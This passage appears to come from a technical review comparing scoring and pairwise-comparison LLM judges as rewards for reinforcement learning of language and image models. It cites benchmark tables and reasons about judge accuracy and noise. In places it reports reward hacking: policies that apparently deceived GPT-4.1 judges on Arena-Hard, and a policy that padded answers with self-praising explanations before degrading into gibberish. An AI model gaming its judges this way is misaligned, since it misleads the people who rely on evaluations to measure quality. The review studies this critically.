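The two Llama policies trained with reasoning judges were also evaluated on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a fixed opponent's. The table gives their percentage scores on the benchmark's two parts.

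| Reward used in training | Judge used in training | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Qwen3-4B | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Comparisons | Qwen3-8B | 90.8 | 86.2 |

The 47-point gap on hard prompts favors comparison, but the comparing judge had twice as many parameters as the scoring judge, so part of the gap could be due to a better judge.

Arena-Hard also favors the second policy because it compares answers, and this policy was trained to win comparisons. The first was trained to raise a score. On a benchmark that scores single answers, the second policy's advantage might shrink or reverse.

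The scores don't measure quality. A policy with 8 billion parameters nearly matched OpenAI's o3, a far stronger model, which scored 92.4 and 86.8 on the same two parts. Liu and colleagues attribute both policies' results to deception that also works on GPT-4.1. The higher score on hard prompts may therefore mean only that training on comparisons produced more effective deception.

### One reference answer instead of every pair

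Comparing every answer with a single reference takes about as many judge calls as scoring each answer. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) pick the reference at random from the group of answers. An answer gets a reward of +1 if it beats the reference and −1 otherwise, and this reward serves directly as the advantage. A group of 16 needs about 16 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

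Comparing each answer with only one reference makes its reward noisier. Suppose a group contains answers A, B, C and D, ranked from best to worst. B gets +1 if the reference is C or D but −1 if it is A. Over many prompts, better answers still win more often.

An unusually good or bad reference also causes nearly every answer in a group to get the same reward. Jia and colleagues discard such groups. With 16 answers, they drop a prompt if the split between wins and losses is 13 to 3 or more uneven.

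They used this method to train Qwen3-32B-Base to write Chinese texts, from essays to social media posts. Their judge writes criteria and a critique, then scores both answers side by side, and only the order of the two scores counts. A second policy got its reward from a conventional reward model.

| Measure | Conventional reward model | Comparing judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on creative writing pairs (%) | 64.7 | 57.5 |
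| Accuracy on everyday writing pairs (%) | 62.8 | 54.8 |
| Policy's score on the internal writing test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Average length of the policy's answers | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Average length of needless self-explanation | 417 | 58 |

The pairwise judge was less accurate than the conventional reward model but provided a better reward for training. The policy trained with the conventional model learned to pad its answers with explanations of how well they met the request, and eventually wrote gibberish. That policy still scored higher than the one trained with the pairwise judge on WritingBench, a public benchmark with an automatic judge.

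These results don't isolate the effect of comparison, because the conventional model wrote no feedback, learned from different data and used ordinary GRPO. The advantage also nearly disappeared when training started from a model that could already write well. Human raters judged the two policies equal in 120 of 166 cases. They preferred the policy trained with the comparing judge in 28 cases and the other policy in 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

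A reference can also come from another model and stay the same throughout training. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters as the judge. They trained some policies on its comparisons of each answer with one GPT-4o had written in advance, and others on its scores. Both methods used the same prompts and one judge call per answer. The table gives averages over five chat and writing benchmarks.

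| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.30 | 53.95 |
| Scores from 1 to 10 | 35.79 | 62.99 |
| Comparison with GPT-4o's answer | 39.94 | 66.97 |
| Scores from 1 to 10, with criteria for each prompt | 40.11 | 67.08 |

Comparison beat plain scoring by about 4 points for both policies. This is a much fairer test than the Arena-Hard results because both methods used the same judge. But the comparing judge also saw GPT-4o's answer, and scoring did just as well once the judge had criteria written for the prompt. Plain scoring may have suffered more from the lack of a clear standard than from the lack of a second answer.

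The averages also hide differences between benchmarks. For both policies, plain scoring did slightly better on Arena-Hard v1 and a creative writing benchmark, while comparison did better on the other three. GPT-4o judged all five benchmarks, so training policies to beat GPT-4o's answers may have given the comparison reward a further advantage.

A fixed reference gives no signal if every answer in a group loses to it. In a group of eight, if each answer has a 10% chance of winning, all eight lose 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time. A reference from the policy's own group avoids this because it improves along with the policy.

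Huang and colleagues use the judge's written feedback, which the other rewards do not use, to solve the problem. When a whole group fails, the policy reads its failed answers and the judge's critiques, then writes revised versions. If a revision beats GPT-4o's answer, it replaces one of the failures, so the group again contains both good and bad examples. The policy also learns from its attempts at revision. These changes raised the average from 39.94 to 50.19 for Llama and from 66.97 to 69.26 for Qwen. Llama's gain was more than twice its gain from replacing plain scores with comparisons.

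### Scoring the whole group together

A judge can also read all the answers in one prompt and score each one. *AffectOmni* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train a model that answers questions about people's emotions and intentions in videos. The judge must compare four answers before giving scores that distinguish between them.

When the judge scored answers separately, more than 73% of the scores fell between 9 and 10. When it scored them together, the scores were more spread out, and the standard deviation within a group, as a share of the mean, rose from 0.049 to 0.138. The researchers had rescaled all the scores to run from 1 to 10.

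A wider spread of scores is useful only if the scores rank the answers correctly. The *AffectOmni* prompt requires the judge to give different scores even to equally good answers, which alone could widen the spread. When answers share a prompt, their scores can also depend on the order in which they appear, as Frohmann and colleagues found for preference pairs.

Wang and colleagues report that scoring the answers together raised accuracy on IntentBench, their main benchmark, from 69.78% to 71.89%. But they report the same two figures in their test of different rewards, where one model reached 69.78% with a reward that covers attention to people, and another reached 71.89% with a reward that also covers the order of events. If these are the same two models, the extra reward could explain some or all of the gain.

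### Scores that learn from preference pairs

The opposite approach is to train the judge on preference pairs, then have it score single answers during policy training. J1 and PaTaRM learn to score this way. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to images. Its judge writes criteria for each image, checks the image against them and then gives a score.

They first tried a reward based on the Bradley–Terry model, which always grows with the gap between the two scores. On a suitable scale, a gap of 1 point gives a reward of 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. The judge therefore kept moving its scores for good images toward the top of the scale and for bad ones toward the bottom. Such a judge ranks clear cases correctly, but its scores can no longer reflect small differences.

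They solve this by no longer rewarding the gap once it is large enough. As in PaTaRM, the judge scores each image in a pair several times, here eight, and each score is compared with the other image's average. A score earns a fixed 1 point if it falls on the correct side of that average by at least a set margin.

This agrees only partly with PaTaRM, whose training collapsed when every positive margin earned the same reward. Bai and colleagues set the margin to zero for edited images, which amounts to the same constant reward, and reported no collapse. Both methods cap the reward, but the evidence doesn't show how it should rise below the cap.

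Training on preference pairs raised the image judge's accuracy from 65.8% to 67.9% (excluding ties) on one set of generated images and from 53.0% to 58.2% on one set of edited images. As a reward, the judge improved all the image generators that Bai and colleagues tested, and it matched EditScore, a scoring judge eight times its size. After 300 steps, the spread of rewards within a group had shrunk by 15% with the new judge and by 51% with EditScore, so the new judge still distinguished between images after the policy had improved. Bai and colleagues didn't train a generator with a comparing judge, so their results show that the judge's scores make a useful reward but don't show whether they work better than comparisons.

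For text, *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a scoring judge with a comparing judge, both trained from the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same 21,000 preference pairs. The scoring judge was again rewarded when its score for an answer fell on the correct side of the other answer's average score. With a Bradley–Terry reward, its training collapsed, as the image experiments would suggest.

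| Judge | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Comparing | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

The scoring judge and the pairwise judge were almost equally accurate on average. Across a wider set of benchmarks, the scoring judge gave tied scores on 8.2% of pairs. If those ties were counted as errors, giving each one half credit instead would raise the scoring judge's accuracy by about 4 points and probably put it ahead of the pairwise judge.

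Song and colleagues then used the scoring judge as a reward for Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with RRM and RM-R1, two pairwise judges from other groups. They tested the resulting policies on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with an answer key, so a policy couldn't gain points by fooling a judge.

With one score per answer, the policy's accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, higher than with RRM. With the average of four scores per answer, it reached 56.6%, which was also higher than with RM-R1. Scoring eight answers four times each takes 32 calls, the same number as the comparing judges needed. Comparing every pair once would take only 28 calls, so Song and colleagues didn't test scoring against the kinds of comparison that need fewer calls.

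The judge that gives one score per answer took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for RM-R1. The scoring judge took 22 hours longer to train but saved 61 hours when training the policy. But the three judges were trained on different data, so the policies' results don't isolate the effect of the format either.

### Which errors matter in training

Yu tested whether general models rank several attempts at the same task more accurately by scoring them or by comparing them. Two Gemini models judged text descriptions of a simulated spacecraft landing on the Moon. They scored each description from 0 to 10, compared two at a time, or ranked a whole group in one call. The simulator's reward determined the correct order. The table gives accuracy with half credit for ties.

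| Judge | Scoring (%) | Ranking a group (%) | Comparing two (%) | Tied scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1 | 64.3 | 65.2 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3 | 65.7 | 66.0 | 50 |

Pairwise comparison was 8 to 10 points more accurate than absolute scoring, and ranking a group was nearly as accurate as pairwise comparison. A single ranking of eight attempts gives the order of all 28 pairs, so it takes far less compute than comparing each pair separately.

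About half of the pairs derived from scores were ties. The stronger judge tied more often than the weaker one because it gave almost half of the descriptions a 0 or a 9. When the scores differed, the two judges were right about 63% and 61% of the time, only a few points below their accuracy when comparing. Expected scores might therefore have closed much of the gap, but Yu tested only the printed scores.

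Low accuracy doesn't always ruin a reward. Yu also trained policies on perfect comparisons, and then on comparisons with about a quarter of the verdicts reversed in different ways. In the simplest version of the method, the final result was 262 points without errors, 258 when the errors affected mostly close pairs, 250 when a position bias caused them, and 70 when they affected all pairs equally.

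Yu proves why the last two kinds do so little harm. When two attempts are nearly equal, the judge's errors go in both directions and cancel out over many comparisons, and a bias toward the first position cancels out if the order is random. Both slow down learning without changing its average direction. The same reasoning applies to forced choices between equally good answers, but not to a judge that consistently prefers long or assertive answers, because that preference pushes the policy the same way every time.

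Errors on close pairs can still be a problem if most pairs are close. In another experiment, Flash-Lite ranked the attempts while a policy learned to land on the left half of the pad, a requirement missing from the simulator's own reward. In all five runs, nearly every attempt that didn't crash ended on the left. But the policy landed in only 27% of attempts, compared with 92% when it learned from perfect comparisons. Almost all early attempts crashed, and the judge picked the better of two similar crashes only 53% of the time. Yu didn't train a policy on the judge's scores, so it's unclear whether comparison's higher accuracy led to better landings than scoring would have.
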